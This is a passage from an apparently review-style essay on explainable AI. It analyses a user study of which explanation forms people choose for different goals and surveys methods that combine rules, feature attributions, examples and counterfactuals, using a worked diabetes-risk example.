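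Chen and colleagues expected examples to be especially useful to people who know little about a task, because noticing that the AI was wrong on similar cases takes no expertise. The five participants who had scored lowest when working alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with examples. But this is weak evidence, because people picked for their low scores tend to do better next time anyway.

Experts also judge explanations by what they already know. Jin, Fan and colleagues analysed data from 35 neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours from scans, with the help of an AI and maps of the scan regions that influenced its predictions. The surgeons rated how closely each map matched their own clinical judgement, from 0 to 10. The average was 6.45 when they agreed with the AI and 3.82 when they disagreed. How well a map matched their judgement may have influenced whether surgeons agreed with the AI,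 or surgeons who already agreed may have rated its maps more generously.

Checking a map against medical knowledge is a good way to catch an AI's errors if its maps look worse when its predictions are worse. Jin and colleagues tested this for 16 algorithms by measuring how closely the share of the highlighted area inside the tumour tracked the probability the AI gave to the correct grade. The correlation was about 0.5 for the best algorithms and 0.13 for the worst. So even a surgeon who knows exactly where to look would learn only a limited amount from the map about whether to trust the prediction.

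## Which forms do people choose and combine for which goals?

Chen, Liao and colleagues' 26 participants were all deciding whether to believe a prediction, and they split almost evenly between attributions and examples. Someone who wants to lower a predicted risk, or to explain it to a relative, may need different information. In the EUCA study, Jin and colleagues let people choose among the forms for each of the eleven goals, though not every form was available for every goal.

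### How the study worked

In 2019 the researchers recruited 32 adults in Greater Vancouver through posters in libraries and community centres and through online notice boards. The participants were 19 to 73 years old, half were women, and none had technical knowledge of AI or data science. The researchers interviewed each person individually, for an average of 67 minutes.

The interviews used four invented tasks:

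- House: using an AI to estimate the selling price of one's house
- Health: using an AI to predict one's own risk of diabetes
- Car: deciding whether to buy a self-driving car
- Bird: using a bird recognition tool to prepare for a biology exam

Illustrated storyboards introduced each task and the goals that suited it. For example, the health storyboard introduced the goal of trading off objectives with a warning that an insurance company might use the prediction to set the person's premium.

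In the first round, participants said whether they would want an explanation and what information they would ask for. In the second, the interviewer explained a set of cards, each showing one form of explanation for the task. For each goal, participants picked the cards they found useful, ranked them and gave their reasons. They could also alter a card or draw a new one. Finally, they said whether their chosen cards would meet the goal.

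The thirteen kinds of card were the eight forms, the four kinds of contextual information (input, output, performance and dataset), and a flow chart as a second way to draw a decision tree. The analysis covers 248 card sets, or about eight per person.

### What people chose

The table gives the percentage of card sets that included five of the thirteen cards:

| Goal | Card sets | Feature attribution | Similar example | Counterfactual example | Decision rule | Performance |
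|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrate trust | 38 | 45 | 39 | 18 | 42 | 53 |
| Ensure safety | 10 | 90 | 70 | not offered | 20 | 60 |
| Detect bias | 20 | 60 | 45 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Examine an unexpected prediction | 46 | 61 | 54 | 28 | 33 | 43 |
| Examine an expected prediction | 21 | 62 | 57 | 38 | 33 | 29 |
| Differentiate similar cases | 14 | 36 | 29 | 71 | 86 | 0 |
| Learn from the AI | 14 | 57 | 50 | 57 | 86 | 0 |
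| Improve the predicted outcome | 22 | 50 | 36 | 82 | 14 | 18 |
| Communicate with others | 38 | 71 | 37 | 29 | 34 | 45 |
| Generate a report | 14 | 36 | 36 | 29 | 86 | 0 |
| Trade off objectives | 11 | 73 | 36 | 9 | 18 | 64 |

Feature attribution appeared in at least half of the card sets for eight of the eleven goals, and in 143 of the 248 sets overall. Counterfactual examples and rules were very popular for a few goals and unpopular for most others.

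Ease of understanding alone did not determine how often people chose a card. Jin and colleagues gave decision trees their lowest rating for user-friendliness, one star out of three, and seven participants found them difficult to interpret. Yet people chose decision trees 105 times and decision rules, which have two stars, 98 times.

### Checking a prediction

No form stood out when people wanted to decide whether to trust the AI. Nine of the thirteen cards each appeared in 34% to 53% of the sets for that goal. Jin and colleagues concluded that there were "no definite patterns" in how people chose forms to check a prediction, and that the choice depended on the task, the goal and the person.

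For trust, participants most often chose the output and performance cards (53% each), neither of which describes how the model reasons. One participant said that judging a medical prediction takes professional knowledge, so "I just know the accuracy and that'll be fine." Others preferred to test the AI themselves, for example by driving the car. Some looked for signs of quality outside the system, such as the company's reputation, government approval, or a person who would be liable if something went wrong.

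People could trust an example just because the patient in it resembled them. A 33-year-old participant doubted that she would get diabetes until she read about a patient who sounded a lot like her. She said the example "kind of got me in the gut". But the card did not show whether the resemblance was medically relevant, or how many similar people never developed the disease. Wang, Yang and colleagues warned about this representativeness heuristic, which here made an explanation more attractive.

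To assess safety and bias, people wanted to know how the AI performed in particular conditions. They asked to see extreme cases, such as a dog running into the road, and whether the training data included people like themselves. They could not learn either from an average accuracy figure. In the health task, some participants pointed out that diabetes risk differs between ethnic groups, so they wanted the model to take ethnicity into account.

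When a prediction surprised them, most participants wanted to know why, and many asked for a list of key features. Some planned to check whether the AI was missing information they had. Others were confident in their own judgement and said they would stop trusting the AI and not read its explanation.

Participants also said they had less reason to read an explanation when they agreed with the prediction, but they chose an average of 4.8 cards per set for expected predictions and 4.7 for unexpected ones. Picking up another card took almost no effort, so they probably chose more cards than they would read in practice.

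### Improving an outcome

People had much clearer preferences when they wanted a better prediction, such as a higher house price or a lower risk of diabetes. Counterfactual examples appeared in 82% of the sets they chose and feature shapes in 59%, while rules appeared in only 14%. One participant called the counterfactual "the only one that really tells me that I can do something". A counterfactual gives a change that would be enough to get the better prediction, while a feature shape shows how much difference each further step would make. A participant in the health task said she would look at where she was on the exercise curve, because more exercise would be less worthwhile if the curve was flat there.

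Participants ignored features they could not change, and some found them discouraging. One person who saw how house size and the number of rooms affected the price said, "It just gives me the feeling of disappointment."

Half of the sets for this goal included feature attribution. Some participants used it in a risky way, treating the largest contribution as the best thing to change. One concluded that she should eat differently instead of going to the gym every day, because body weight had a longer bar than exercise. Maria would start with her blood sugar if she followed this strategy, because it has the larger contribution. But getting her BMI below 30 would also cancel her flag, and it might be easier.

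Many participants went further and assumed that changing a feature would change the real outcome. Only a few asked for medical evidence that it would. Jin and colleagues therefore suggest designers warn people that a feature important to the prediction may not cause the outcome.

### Differentiating, learning and reporting

Rules appeared in 12 of the 14 sets (86%) for each of three goals: differentiating similar cases, learning from the AI and generating a report. All three goals came only from the bird task, so these results are not independent evidence that people like rules. Two of the goals also required writing. The exam described in the storyboards would ask for a short statement on how to recognise a bird and another on how to tell different birds apart. Rules gave participants wording they could use, and two participants said they chose rules because they had to write.

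The results therefore support the narrower claim that people want explanations in words when they have to produce words. They do not show that Maria's doctor would choose a rule to tell two diseases apart. The sample is also small, so a standard 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 14 is wide, from about 57% to 98%.

None of the sets for these three goals included the performance card. People preparing for an exam seem to have taken the tool's accuracy for granted once they decided to use it. Several had said they would learn from an AI only if it was reliable enough.

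### Communicating and trading off objectives

To discuss a prediction with family or a doctor, people mostly chose feature attribution (71%) and output (55%). Many said they would present the AI's performance first, because the other person would have to trust the AI before its reasons could matter. In the health task, Jin and colleagues found no distinct difference between what people would show their family and their doctor.

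Some people whose goal was to trade off objectives used explanations to dispute a prediction. One participant expected an insurer to raise her payments because of the AI's prediction and wanted to know what it was based on, possibly to discredit it. This goal requires forms that expose weaknesses in the prediction, which may be why input and performance each appeared in 64% of the sets.

### How many forms people combined

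The published totals allow a simple calculation. Adding up the choices for all thirteen cards gives 1,128 cards in 248 sets:

| Cards | Times chosen | Average per set |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | 239 | 1.0 |
| Example-based | 286 | 1.2 |
| Rule-based | 277 | 1.1 |
| Contextual information | 326 | 1.3 |
| All | 1,128 | 4.5 |

The average set therefore had about 4.5 cards, of which about 3.2 explained the prediction with features, examples or rules. If the flow chart and the decision tree count as one form, the second average is between 2.9 and 3.2, depending on how often people picked both. The totals leave out the few cards that participants drew themselves.

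People chose about one card from each family on average, but a typical set may not have contained one of each, since some people choosing three examples and others choosing three rules would produce similar averages. The size and content of the sets also varied with the goal. Sets averaged 3.3 cards for reports and 5.2 for trading off objectives. Contextual information varied most, from 0.3 cards per set for differentiating similar cases to 2.3 for trading off objectives.

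### Which cards and goals went together

The published selection rates do not show which cards people put in the same set. The interviews suggest that an example pairs naturally with the input card, which shows the person's own data.

An example is useful only if readers can compare it with their own case. If Maria saw the record of a patient with high blood sugar and a BMI under 30, she would need her own record next to it to notice that only the BMI differs. One participant wanted her own house at the top of the screen and the other houses beside it in columns, as on a product comparison website.

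The study's data are public, so anyone could count the pairs, but popular cards often appear together by chance. Feature attribution was in 143 of the 248 sets and similar examples were in 110. If people had chosen the two independently, both would have appeared in about 63 sets (143 × 110 / 248). Only a clearly higher count would suggest that people saw them as a pair.

Jin and colleagues did map the goals, grouping them by the cards people chose for each. The map has four clusters:

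- trust, communication and unexpected predictions
- safety, bias and trading off objectives
- expected predictions and improving the outcome
- differentiating similar cases, learning and reports

Jin and colleagues read the map as support for two broad motives, checking the AI's predictions and improving one's own situation. The support is weak because the map used the number of times people chose each card, not the percentage, so goals with similar numbers of card sets would tend to land near each other regardless of what people preferred. The three goals in the first cluster have the most card sets (38, 38 and 46). The three in the last cluster have 14 each and came from a single task.

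### Why people combined forms

Participants often combined forms because one supplied what another lacked. In the bird task, many wanted both words and pictures. A rule about bill shape and tail length was precise, but one person complained that "it could apply to so many other birds". A picture with highlighted regions showed which bird it was, but a reader could overlook a detail or misjudge a colour.

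Several participants also wanted to combine forms to get more detail without crowding the screen. They wanted to start with a list of important features and click on one to see its curve. A designer could therefore offer several forms without displaying them all at once.

Many of the changes people asked for would also combine forms or add contextual information to them:

| Form | Difficulty | What people asked for |
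|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | People took features for causes or assumed they act independently | A ranking first, with exact numbers on request |
| Feature shape | A curve ignores the other features, and many curves are tiring | A mark at their own position on the curve |
| Feature interaction | Only a few people read the heatmap correctly | Only the pairs of features that matter most |
| Similar example | Differing predictions were confusing, and long records were hard to compare | A side-by-side table with the important features highlighted |
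| Typical example | Only seven people clearly understood the idea | Several typical cases for each class, and rare but dangerous cases |
| Counterfactual example | Some people mistook the highlighted differences for the most important features | A choice of the outcome to compare with, and changes only to features they control |
| Decision rule | Long rules were tiring, and some people took rules for instructions that humans had given the AI | A short version first, with the parts that apply to them highlighted |
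| Decision tree | It contained too much information | Their own branch highlighted |

In most of these requests, people wanted the explanation to reflect their own case, even when its form describes the model as a whole. One participant suggested that a feature shape should hold all the other features at the user's own values. Maria's blood sugar curve would then rise by 45 points, the change she would see in her own score, instead of the average 37.5.

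Jin and colleagues also suggest that combining forms may reduce confirmation bias and other errors of reasoning. The card sets provide no evidence on this, because participants never used them to make decisions. Someone combining forms could still choose cards that all support what they already believe.

### Did the combinations meet people's goals?

Participants judged that their chosen cards would meet the goal in 231 of 279 responses (83%), which is encouraging for designers who want to build explanations from these forms. But participants were rating sets they had just put together themselves, and nobody rated a card on its own for comparison, so the result doesn't show that a combination is better than the best single card in it.

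The study's reports give three totals, each counting something different. The largest is the 309 data points in *EUCA dataset* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021). Each data point covers one participant, one task and one goal, and has columns for whether the person would accept the AI, whether they wanted an explanation, which cards they chose, and whether the cards met their needs. The 279 responses are answers to whether the cards met people's needs, and the selection rates are based on the 248 card sets.

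The gap between 309 and 248 is probably mostly responses in which people chose no cards. Jin and colleagues' two reports on the study support this. For improving an outcome, the 2021 report counts 18 choices of counterfactual examples out of 26 responses, while the 2023 report counts the same 18 out of 22. For communication, both count 27 choices of feature attribution, out of 46 responses in the first report and 38 in the second. The 4 responses missing for improving an outcome therefore included no counterfactual examples, and the 8 missing for communication included no feature attribution. Some participants had said they would talk to their family without mentioning the AI, so they may have had no use for any card. The total of 279 is harder to explain, but because it is larger than 248, it must include some responses without a counted card set.

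With the larger totals, the rate falls from 82% to 69% for counterfactual examples and from 71% to 59% for feature attribution in communication. If every data point without a positive answer counts as a failure, the combinations met the goal in 75% of cases instead of 83%. The selection rates are best read as preferences among people who wanted some explanation.

### How much did the content and appearance of the cards matter?

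The participants had never used the AI systems they were judging. Jin and colleagues invented the scenarios because real systems in hospitals, banks or courts are hard to access, and they acknowledge that people's answers were conjecture. They also filled in the cards by hand with plausible placeholder features. Because no algorithm produced the explanations, participants could not discover that an attribution was unfaithful or that two forms conflicted.

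A few people chose a card for its content, because it mentioned a feature they cared about. The interviewers asked what they would do if that feature were absent, but a different choice of features might still have changed the ranking of the forms.

The way a form was drawn mattered too. A decision tree and a decision flow chart have the same logical structure, but people chose them at very different rates:

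| Goal | Decision tree | Flow chart |
|---|---|---|
| Ensure safety | 60% | 10% |
| Examine an unexpected prediction | 50% | 28% |
| Differentiate similar cases | 29% | 57% |
| Learn from the AI | 57% | 71% |

The two columns differ by as much as many of the forms differ from each other, so form alone doesn't determine people's choices. A low rate for one form may mean only that its card was badly designed. After the first five interviews, the researchers redesigned some cards. They marked the user's position on the curves and removed variations that people found hard to read, such as rules in a table.

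Some rates are also too low because people were not always offered the card. Feature shapes suit data in tables, so the car and bird tasks had no feature-shape card. The 25% rate for detecting bias still counts all 20 card sets for that goal, from both the health and car tasks. If half of those sets came from the car task, people chose feature shapes in about 50% of the sets where that card was available. That would make sense, because a curve or table for gender or ethnicity shows directly whether the prediction changes with that feature.

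Jin and colleagues offer the numbers for reference only and say designers should not use them to choose forms without consulting their own users. They recommend controlled experiments to separate the effects of form, content, picture, task and type of user. Until someone runs these experiments, the safest findings are those where a large difference in the numbers matches a reason people gave, such as people's preference for counterfactual examples when they wanted to improve an outcome.

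### Do experts want the same things?

Doctors can judge medical reasoning for themselves, so they may have less need to rely on an accuracy figure. In *Towards End-User-Centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh quote neurosurgeons who used a tumour-grading AI that explained its predictions with colour maps. One surgeon could not tell why the highlighted regions mattered. Another said, "The color maps were just pretty, but they didn't explain anything." He compared this to asking how to make a car move and being shown a picture of its dashboard with some buttons coloured red.

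The second surgeon wanted the AI to point out the significant features, describe them, and reason from them to a diagnosis, as a radiologist does in a written report. A colour map shows only where a feature is. A description might add that the region absorbs a contrast dye, and the reasoning would connect this to a high grade of tumour. Lay people in the bird task asked for much the same combination, with pictures and text together.

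Lay people also asked to see rare and dangerous driving conditions, and one neurosurgeon wanted to see cases where the AI was wrong, to make sure he could recognise its mistakes. Typical examples would not satisfy either request, since they show the cases a model handles most easily.

Surgeons and lay people differed in how they planned to check a prediction. Surgeons compared the explanation with their own knowledge of tumours, while some lay people in the health task felt unable to do this and relied on stated accuracy. An explanation that helps a doctor catch an error may therefore be of little use to the patient, even if both have the same goal.

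This comparison rests on a few quotations that Jin and colleagues selected for a talk, and the same research group ran both studies. The surgeons could say what was wrong with colour maps, the only form they were reacting to, but they did not choose between maps, examples and rules for different goals.

Many of the healthcare studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed presented only feature attribution, so they could not show whether people would have preferred another form of explanation. In their 2026 review, Ud Din and colleagues report that people were more satisfied with counterfactual images than with heatmaps. This is partly consistent with EUCA, but those people had no medical expertise, and the comparison did not cover a range of goals.

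Differences in tasks and users may explain some of the disagreement in this research. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports many contradictions between studies of explanations for data analysis. It attributes them to poorly described tasks, studies without a realistic context, and too little testing with intended users. It recommends that researchers report expertise in the subject, in AI and in data analysis separately. Maria's doctor, for example, may know a great deal about diabetes and nothing about AI, while a relative who works with data may be able to read a feature interaction plot but not judge whether it makes medical sense.

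## How can several forms be joined in one explanation?

People in the EUCA study joined forms by putting cards next to each other, and several asked for a list of features that would open into curves. Software can do both, and it can also merge forms in a way that cards cannot:

- Side by side: the screen shows several forms at once, and the reader makes the connections.
- On demand: the screen shows one form, and the reader opens another from it.
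- Merged: a single algorithm produces both forms from the same calculation.

A tool can also merge two forms and then reveal them one at a time.

Joining forms is different from joining formats or scopes. Finzel (2025), in *Toward trustworthy AI with integrative explainable AI frameworks*, calls an explanation multimodal if it combines several types of information, such as text and images, and multiscope if it combines local and global explanations. If a program showed Maria's contributions as a bar chart and also described them in text, its explanation would be multimodal, but attribution would still be its only form.

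### Weights with curves

Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019), in *Gamut*, joined feature attribution with feature shape by choosing a kind of model that makes the two almost the same thing. A generalized additive model adds up one curve per feature:

prediction = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is a constant, xᵢ is the value of feature i and fᵢ is its curve. A feature's contribution to a prediction is the height of its curve at the feature's value, so the attributions and the curves cannot contradict each other. In one example, a quality rating of 8 adds $22,295 to one house's predicted price, while a rating of 6 subtracts $14,340 from another's. The model still predicts nearly the same price for both, $190,606 and $188,620, because other features make up the difference.

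Gamut links the curves to a chart of contributions and a table of cases. When a user selects a house, a dot marks its position on every curve. Hovering over a curve shows the price the model would predict if that feature alone changed, and hovering over another house in the table shows its contributions for comparison. The user can therefore go from a feature's contribution to its curve, a hypothetical change or an example. All 12 data scientists who tried Gamut used both the global and local explanations, but they sorted the table by nearest neighbours only a couple of times each.

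The match between weights and curves depends on the model being additive. Maria's is not, because high blood sugar (S) and a BMI of 30 or more (B) bring an extra 15 points together. The additive model that fits the eight profiles best, with F again standing for family history, is

6.25 + 37.5·S + 27.5·B + 10·F

This copy flags the same patients, but every score is off by 3.75 points, and Maria gets 71.25 instead of 75. If the clinic used the copy to explain the original model, Maria would see contributions and curves that matched perfectly, but neither would show the interaction.

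### Features with examples

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, merged features with examples in an image classifier called ProtoPNet. It recognises a bird in four steps:

1. A neural network divides the photo into a 7 × 7 grid and describes each cell with a list of numbers.
2. The classifier compares every cell with every prototype. A prototype here is a stored description of part of a training photo, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow.
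3. For each prototype, it keeps the similarity of the best-matching cell, log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)], where d is the distance between the two descriptions and ε is a tiny constant.
4. It multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each species.

In one photo of a clay-coloured sparrow, the best match for a clay-coloured sparrow's head has a similarity score of 3.954, and the best match for a Brewer's sparrow's head has a score of 1.447. Ignoring ε, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for all others, so a resemblance to one species also counts against the rest. Later training adjusts these weights.

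The result is a feature attribution in which each feature is a resemblance to an example. A heatmap shows which part of the new photo matched, and a patch from a training photo shows what it matched. Chen and colleagues can display real patches because their training replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a photo of the same species.

ProtoPNet uses these comparisons to make its prediction, so the explanation does not come from a second model fitted afterwards. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such networks, says that researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable because its final layer is a simple linear model that relies only on the prototypes. But with 200 species and 10 prototypes for each, a full explanation would have to include 2,000 similarity scores, and a screen with a handful of matches leaves out most of the calculation. The matched patches also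 don't show whether two heads are similar in colour, shape or something else, so *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds explanations of the prototypes themselves.

### Rules with weights

Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), in *XALIGN*, put rules and attributions side by side. They trained a random forest of 200 decision trees to sort German loan applicants into good and bad credit risks. It classified about 76% of the 300 test applicants correctly. They turned every path through every tree into a rule, and calculated attributions with LIME and two versions of SHAP, TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP.

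XALIGN displays the results in one grid per attribution algorithm. Each row is a feature and each column is a range of its values. A cell's colour shows the average attribution for applicants in that range, and the size of the square on top of it shows how many rules for the chosen class use the range. A strong colour with a large square suggests that the range matters by both measures.

For savings below 100 Deutsche Marks, all three attribution algorithms and the rules pointed towards bad credit. For other instalment plans, the three algorithms agreed, but the rules pointed the other way. Someone who had seen only the attributions would have had no reason for caution.

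Such a contradiction doesn't necessarily mean that either form is wrong, because the squares and the colours measure different things. A tree may use a feature in deep branches that few cases reach. Each such use adds to the rule count but barely changes the average prediction. In a second dataset, on ice in clouds, the minimum height of a cloud event appeared in many rules although its attributions were mostly weak. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues also warn that agreement doesn't make the model correct or fair. If the forest has learned a bad pattern, four good explanations should all show it.

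### Rules with counterfactuals

LORE, the method that fits a small tree around one case, combines a rule with counterfactuals. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) first generate about 1,000 artificial cases similar to the original, aiming for half with the same prediction and half with a different one, so that the tree learns where the prediction changes. The path the original case follows through the tree becomes the rule, and paths that lead to a different prediction become candidate counterfactuals.

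In the LORE paper's example, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 applies for a loan. The applicant's path through LORE's decision tree gives the rule "IF age ≤ 25 AND job = clerk AND income ≤ 900 THEN deny". Four other paths end in a loan. Two of them require one change, either an income above 900 or a different job, and the other two require two changes. LORE keeps only the counterfactuals with the fewest changes, so it offers the first two. The rule and the counterfactuals cannot contradict each other, because they are branches of the same tree.

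*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) does the same with any decision tree, whether the tree is the model itself or a surrogate, and lets people query it. A user can require that age never decreases, ask for the nearest case with a different prediction, then withdraw the requirement and ask again. The user can also leave some features open to get an explanation for a whole group of people.

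ReasonX can also compare explanations from two models. State and colleagues trained one tree on each half of a census dataset, to imitate a model that its owner retrains on new data. Both trees predicted that a 61-year-old man earned no more than $50,000. The nearest change that reversed the prediction was a capital gain of 5,095.51 in the first tree and 5,119.01 in the second. Someone who followed the first explanation exactly would therefore have received the same prediction as before from the retrained model. When State and colleagues asked for changes that worked in both trees, ReasonX returned only gains above 5,119.

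### Three designs based on what lay people asked for

Jin and colleagues turned requests from the EUCA study into three more designs. They wrote down what each would have to do and sketched a solution, but did not build or test any of them.

Edge-case reasoning joins examples with information about the model's performance. It searches for cases that meet two conditions:

- f(x) ≠ the true outcome
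- Risk(x) > r

For a case to count as an edge case, the model must be wrong about it, and the harm from that mistake must exceed a limit, r. An edge case for Maria's model could be a patient who has high blood sugar and a family history, scores 50, gets no flag and turns out to have diabetes. A search for similar or typical examples might never show Maria's doctor this patient. Searching for edge cases requires cases with known outcomes, and someone has to decide how harmful each mistake would be.

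A collapsible decision tree reveals a rule on demand. It starts with a few branches and rough predictions, and each branch opens into finer ones. For Maria's score, it might open like this:

| Level | Maria's branch | Scores in the branch |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | S | 40 to 85 |
| Opened once | S and B | 75 to 85 |
| Opened twice | S and B, no F | 75 |

Maria could stop at the second level, where every score is above the threshold of 60. Jin and colleagues require the algorithm to build the tree so that nodes with a close common ancestor are more alike than nodes with a remote one. Otherwise, a closed branch might contain such different cases that its summary would be useless.

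The third design, the customisable counterfactual, combines a counterfactual example with the user's constraints. The user lists features that must stay the same and features that must change, and can set a permitted range for those that change. If Maria listed both blood sugar and BMI as features that must change, the search would have to change both, although changing either one alone would cancel her flag. She would do better to list her family history as a feature that must stay the same and leave the other two unspecified. ReasonX already supports constraints of this kind for decision trees.

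### A joined explanation for Maria

An explanation of Maria's flag could combine the three families in four steps:

| Step | What Maria reads | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The model flags every patient with high blood sugar and a BMI of 30 or more. You have both. | A sufficient reason for the flag, and the other patients it applies to |
| Weights | Everyone starts with 10 points. You got 30 for high blood sugar, 20 for your BMI and 15 for having both, which makes 75. The model flags scores of 60 or more. | How far she is above the threshold, and how much each feature counts |
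| Past case | An earlier patient had high blood sugar, a BMI of 30 or more and a family history of diabetes. The model gave that patient 85 points and a flag. | A whole record that fits the rule, and evidence that a family history can raise the score without changing the flag |
| Smallest change | If your BMI were under 30 and nothing else changed, you would score 40 and the model would not flag you. | A change that would be enough to cancel the flag |

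A designer could show only the rule at first and let Maria open the other steps. The rule is a good place to start because she can check it against her own record without arithmetic. The weights then show that she is 15 points above the threshold, which the rule does not show.

The past case would be more useful if it also showed whether the earlier patient developed diabetes. In the experiment by Chen, Liao and colleagues, people used known outcomes to judge whether the AI was likely to be wrong again. A single case is still weak evidence about the model's track record, especially if the designer chose it because it fits.

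The last step could use either of two changes, since normal blood sugar would also cancel the flag. The change in BMI is smaller, removing 35 points compared with 45 for blood sugar. If Maria cannot lower her BMI, the screen should offer the blood sugar change instead. In either case, the step describes only the effect on her flag, so her doctor has to judge how the change would affect her health.

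### When the forms only seem to conflict

If the third step showed Maria's three nearest cases instead of one, she might conclude that her own flag was a mistake, because the model did not flag two of them. The rule explains why those two patients were not flagged, since one has a BMI under 30 and the other does not have high blood sugar. A designer could therefore use the rule to sort the cases, showing the one that meets it as a similar example and the other two as counterfactuals with the missing condition highlighted.

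The rule and the weights may also seem to conflict over how important each feature is. The rule treats blood sugar and BMI alike, while the weights give 30 points to one and 20 to the other. Both are correct, because the rule explains the flag and the weights explain the score. Labeling each step, for example "why you were flagged" and "how your score adds up", would make this clear.

The choice of attribution method matters more in a joined explanation than in a separate one. If the second step used Shapley values, subtracting the share for Maria's BMI would suggest a score of 47.5, but the last step gives 40. Listing the 15 points for the combination separately avoids this problem, because Maria can see that her score would fall by 20 + 15 points. LIME would cause a different problem, because it gives weight to a family history that Maria doesn't have and that isn't in the rule.

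### When the forms really conflict

Maria's four steps agree because they all come from the exact formula. With an opaque model, a developer might get the weights from LIME, the rule from Anchors and the counterfactual from a search that runs the model directly. Each algorithm would then describe something different: LIME a linear imitation of the model near one case, Anchors a pattern in a sample, and the search the model's own output for one changed case.

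These descriptions can contradict each other even if every algorithm works as intended. If nearly all the sampled patients have a BMI of 30 or more, Anchors returns "IF S THEN flag", while the counterfactual search finds that Maria would lose her flag if her BMI were under 30. Maria cannot tell that the rule allows exceptions unless the screen displays the rule's precision.

Guidotti and colleagues show a similar difference on real data. For one German loan applicant, LORE's rule and the anchor both used credit history, but LORE's rule also used the credit amount, housing and other debtors, while the anchor also used the length of the loan. Even one algorithm can produce different rules when it samples new cases. Over ten runs on the same applicants, with a support vector machine as the model, the average overlap between the features used was 0.32 for anchors and 0.82 for LORE, on a scale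 from 0 to 1.

Deriving every form from one surrogate removes the contradictions between forms, but the surrogate can be wrong. Take the surrogate that flags everyone with high blood sugar and agrees with Maria's model on six of the eight profiles:

| Form | What the surrogate gives | What is true of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | IF S THEN flag | S is enough only together with B |
| Attribution for the flag | S gets all the credit | S and B get equal credit |
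| Similar example | Patient with S alone: flag | Patient with S alone: no flag |
| Counterfactual example | Patient with B alone: no flag | Patient with B alone: no flag |

The four forms are fully consistent, but three of them are wrong. Maria would find no hint that her BMI mattered, and the consistency might even make her trust the explanation more.

In LORE's own tests, its trees imitated the model almost perfectly on the artificial cases used to build them, with an average fidelity score of 0.993 out of 1 across several models and datasets. But on average, the tree and the model agreed on only 58.8% of the changed cases that LORE offered as counterfactuals. In the rest, the tree predicted a new outcome but the model's prediction did not change. LORE places these cases just past one of the tree's thresholds, so a small error in the threshold can make the advice fail. Guidotti and colleagues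 also tried other ways of generating artificial cases, but these led to agreement on 50.1% of counterfactuals or less.

A developer can catch many of these failures by running the original model on the explanation. If a ReasonX counterfactual describes a range of cases, ReasonX draws 10,000 of them and reports how often the model gives the outcome stated in the counterfactual. If it describes a single case, ReasonX checks that case. State and colleagues note that the sampling ignores correlations between features, so the measured fidelity may differ from the fidelity on real people. They also warn that the nearest counterfactual for the surrogate may not be the nearest for the original model.

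The rule for the actual prediction needs checking as well as the counterfactual. The surrogate in the table gives the counterfactual rule "IF no S THEN no flag", which is right for all four profiles it covers, but its rule for Maria's flag is right for only two of four. ReasonX reports a figure for that kind of rule too, and a user can set a minimum, but then some people get no explanation. In a test on the census data with a small surrogate tree, raising the minimum from 80% to 95% reduced the share of cases with a rule from 81% to 70%.

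The safest way to get forms that are both consistent and faithful is to derive them all from the model that makes the predictions. This is possible for additive models, small trees and, with the limits described above, prototype networks. For other models, a developer has to choose between forms that may share a hidden error and forms that may visibly conflict, which at least gives the reader a reason to look further.

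### When a language model writes the explanation

The experts who tried XALIGN suggested a plain-language summary for people who find it hard to connect rules with attributions. A large language model could write the summary and also answer questions. Finzel calls this kind of exchange an explanatory dialogue, in which the person asks for clarification or more detail and the explanation changes in response. A dialogue can join forms on demand, since each question can call for a different form.

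Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, want language models to do more than rephrase. They argue that a list of attributions explains how the algorithm decided, while a nurse or doctor needs to know why a recommendation makes sense for a particular patient. Their proposed systems would draw on medical knowledge, adapt to the reader and put "contextual plausibility" ahead of exhaustive detail about the algorithm where appropriate. They base the proposal on existing theory, fieldwork with six nursing staff and interviews with six AI experts. They illustrate it with mock-ups of screens, so it provides no evidence about how accurate the generated text would be. They ask how to keep such explanations faithful, and allow for systems that work without any other explanation method.

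A system of that kind could write a convincing account of Maria's flag that had nothing to do with the model. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, warn of the same problem in language models that explain their own answers, where nobody can easily look up the true reason. Maria's case is easier, because the model that flagged her is a separate program and anyone with access can run it. A developer can therefore check the text sentence by sentence:

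| Sentence in the text | How to check it |
|---|---|
| "Your BMI and blood sugar together added 15 extra points." | Compare it with the formula |
| "With a BMI under 30, you would not have been flagged." | Run the model on the changed case |
| "Excess weight makes it harder for the body to use insulin." | Look for medical evidence; the model cannot confirm it |
| "That is why the model counts your BMI." | Look at how developers built the model; its outputs do not contain this reason |

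The third sentence may be true and useful to Maria, but it is medical background. The last sentence turns that background into a claim about the model. A reader could easily miss the change, so the text should separate the two kinds of statement and label the source of each.

Dialogue makes the connection to the predictive model more important, because people ask questions that the prepared explanation doesn't cover. Suppose Maria asks what she would score with normal blood sugar. A language model that has only her Shapley values might subtract 37.5 from 75 and answer 37.5. The right answer is 30, which the system can get only by running the changed case through the predictive model. ReasonX suits this kind of dialogue, because it accepts part of one answer as input to the next query. It currently works through a programming interface, so a language model would have to translate Maria's question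 into constraints, and it could make mistakes there too.

Even a text that passes every check can mislead by leaving something out. "High blood sugar added 30 points and your BMI added 20" is correct, but a reader who adds these to the starting 10 gets 60 instead of 75. A developer should also check that the text includes everything needed to reach the stated result. The checks must also use the original model. If the language model received its material from the surrogate that ignores BMI, its text could match that material exactly and still lead Maria to believe that losing weight would not change her flag.

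## Do combined explanations improve understanding and decisions?

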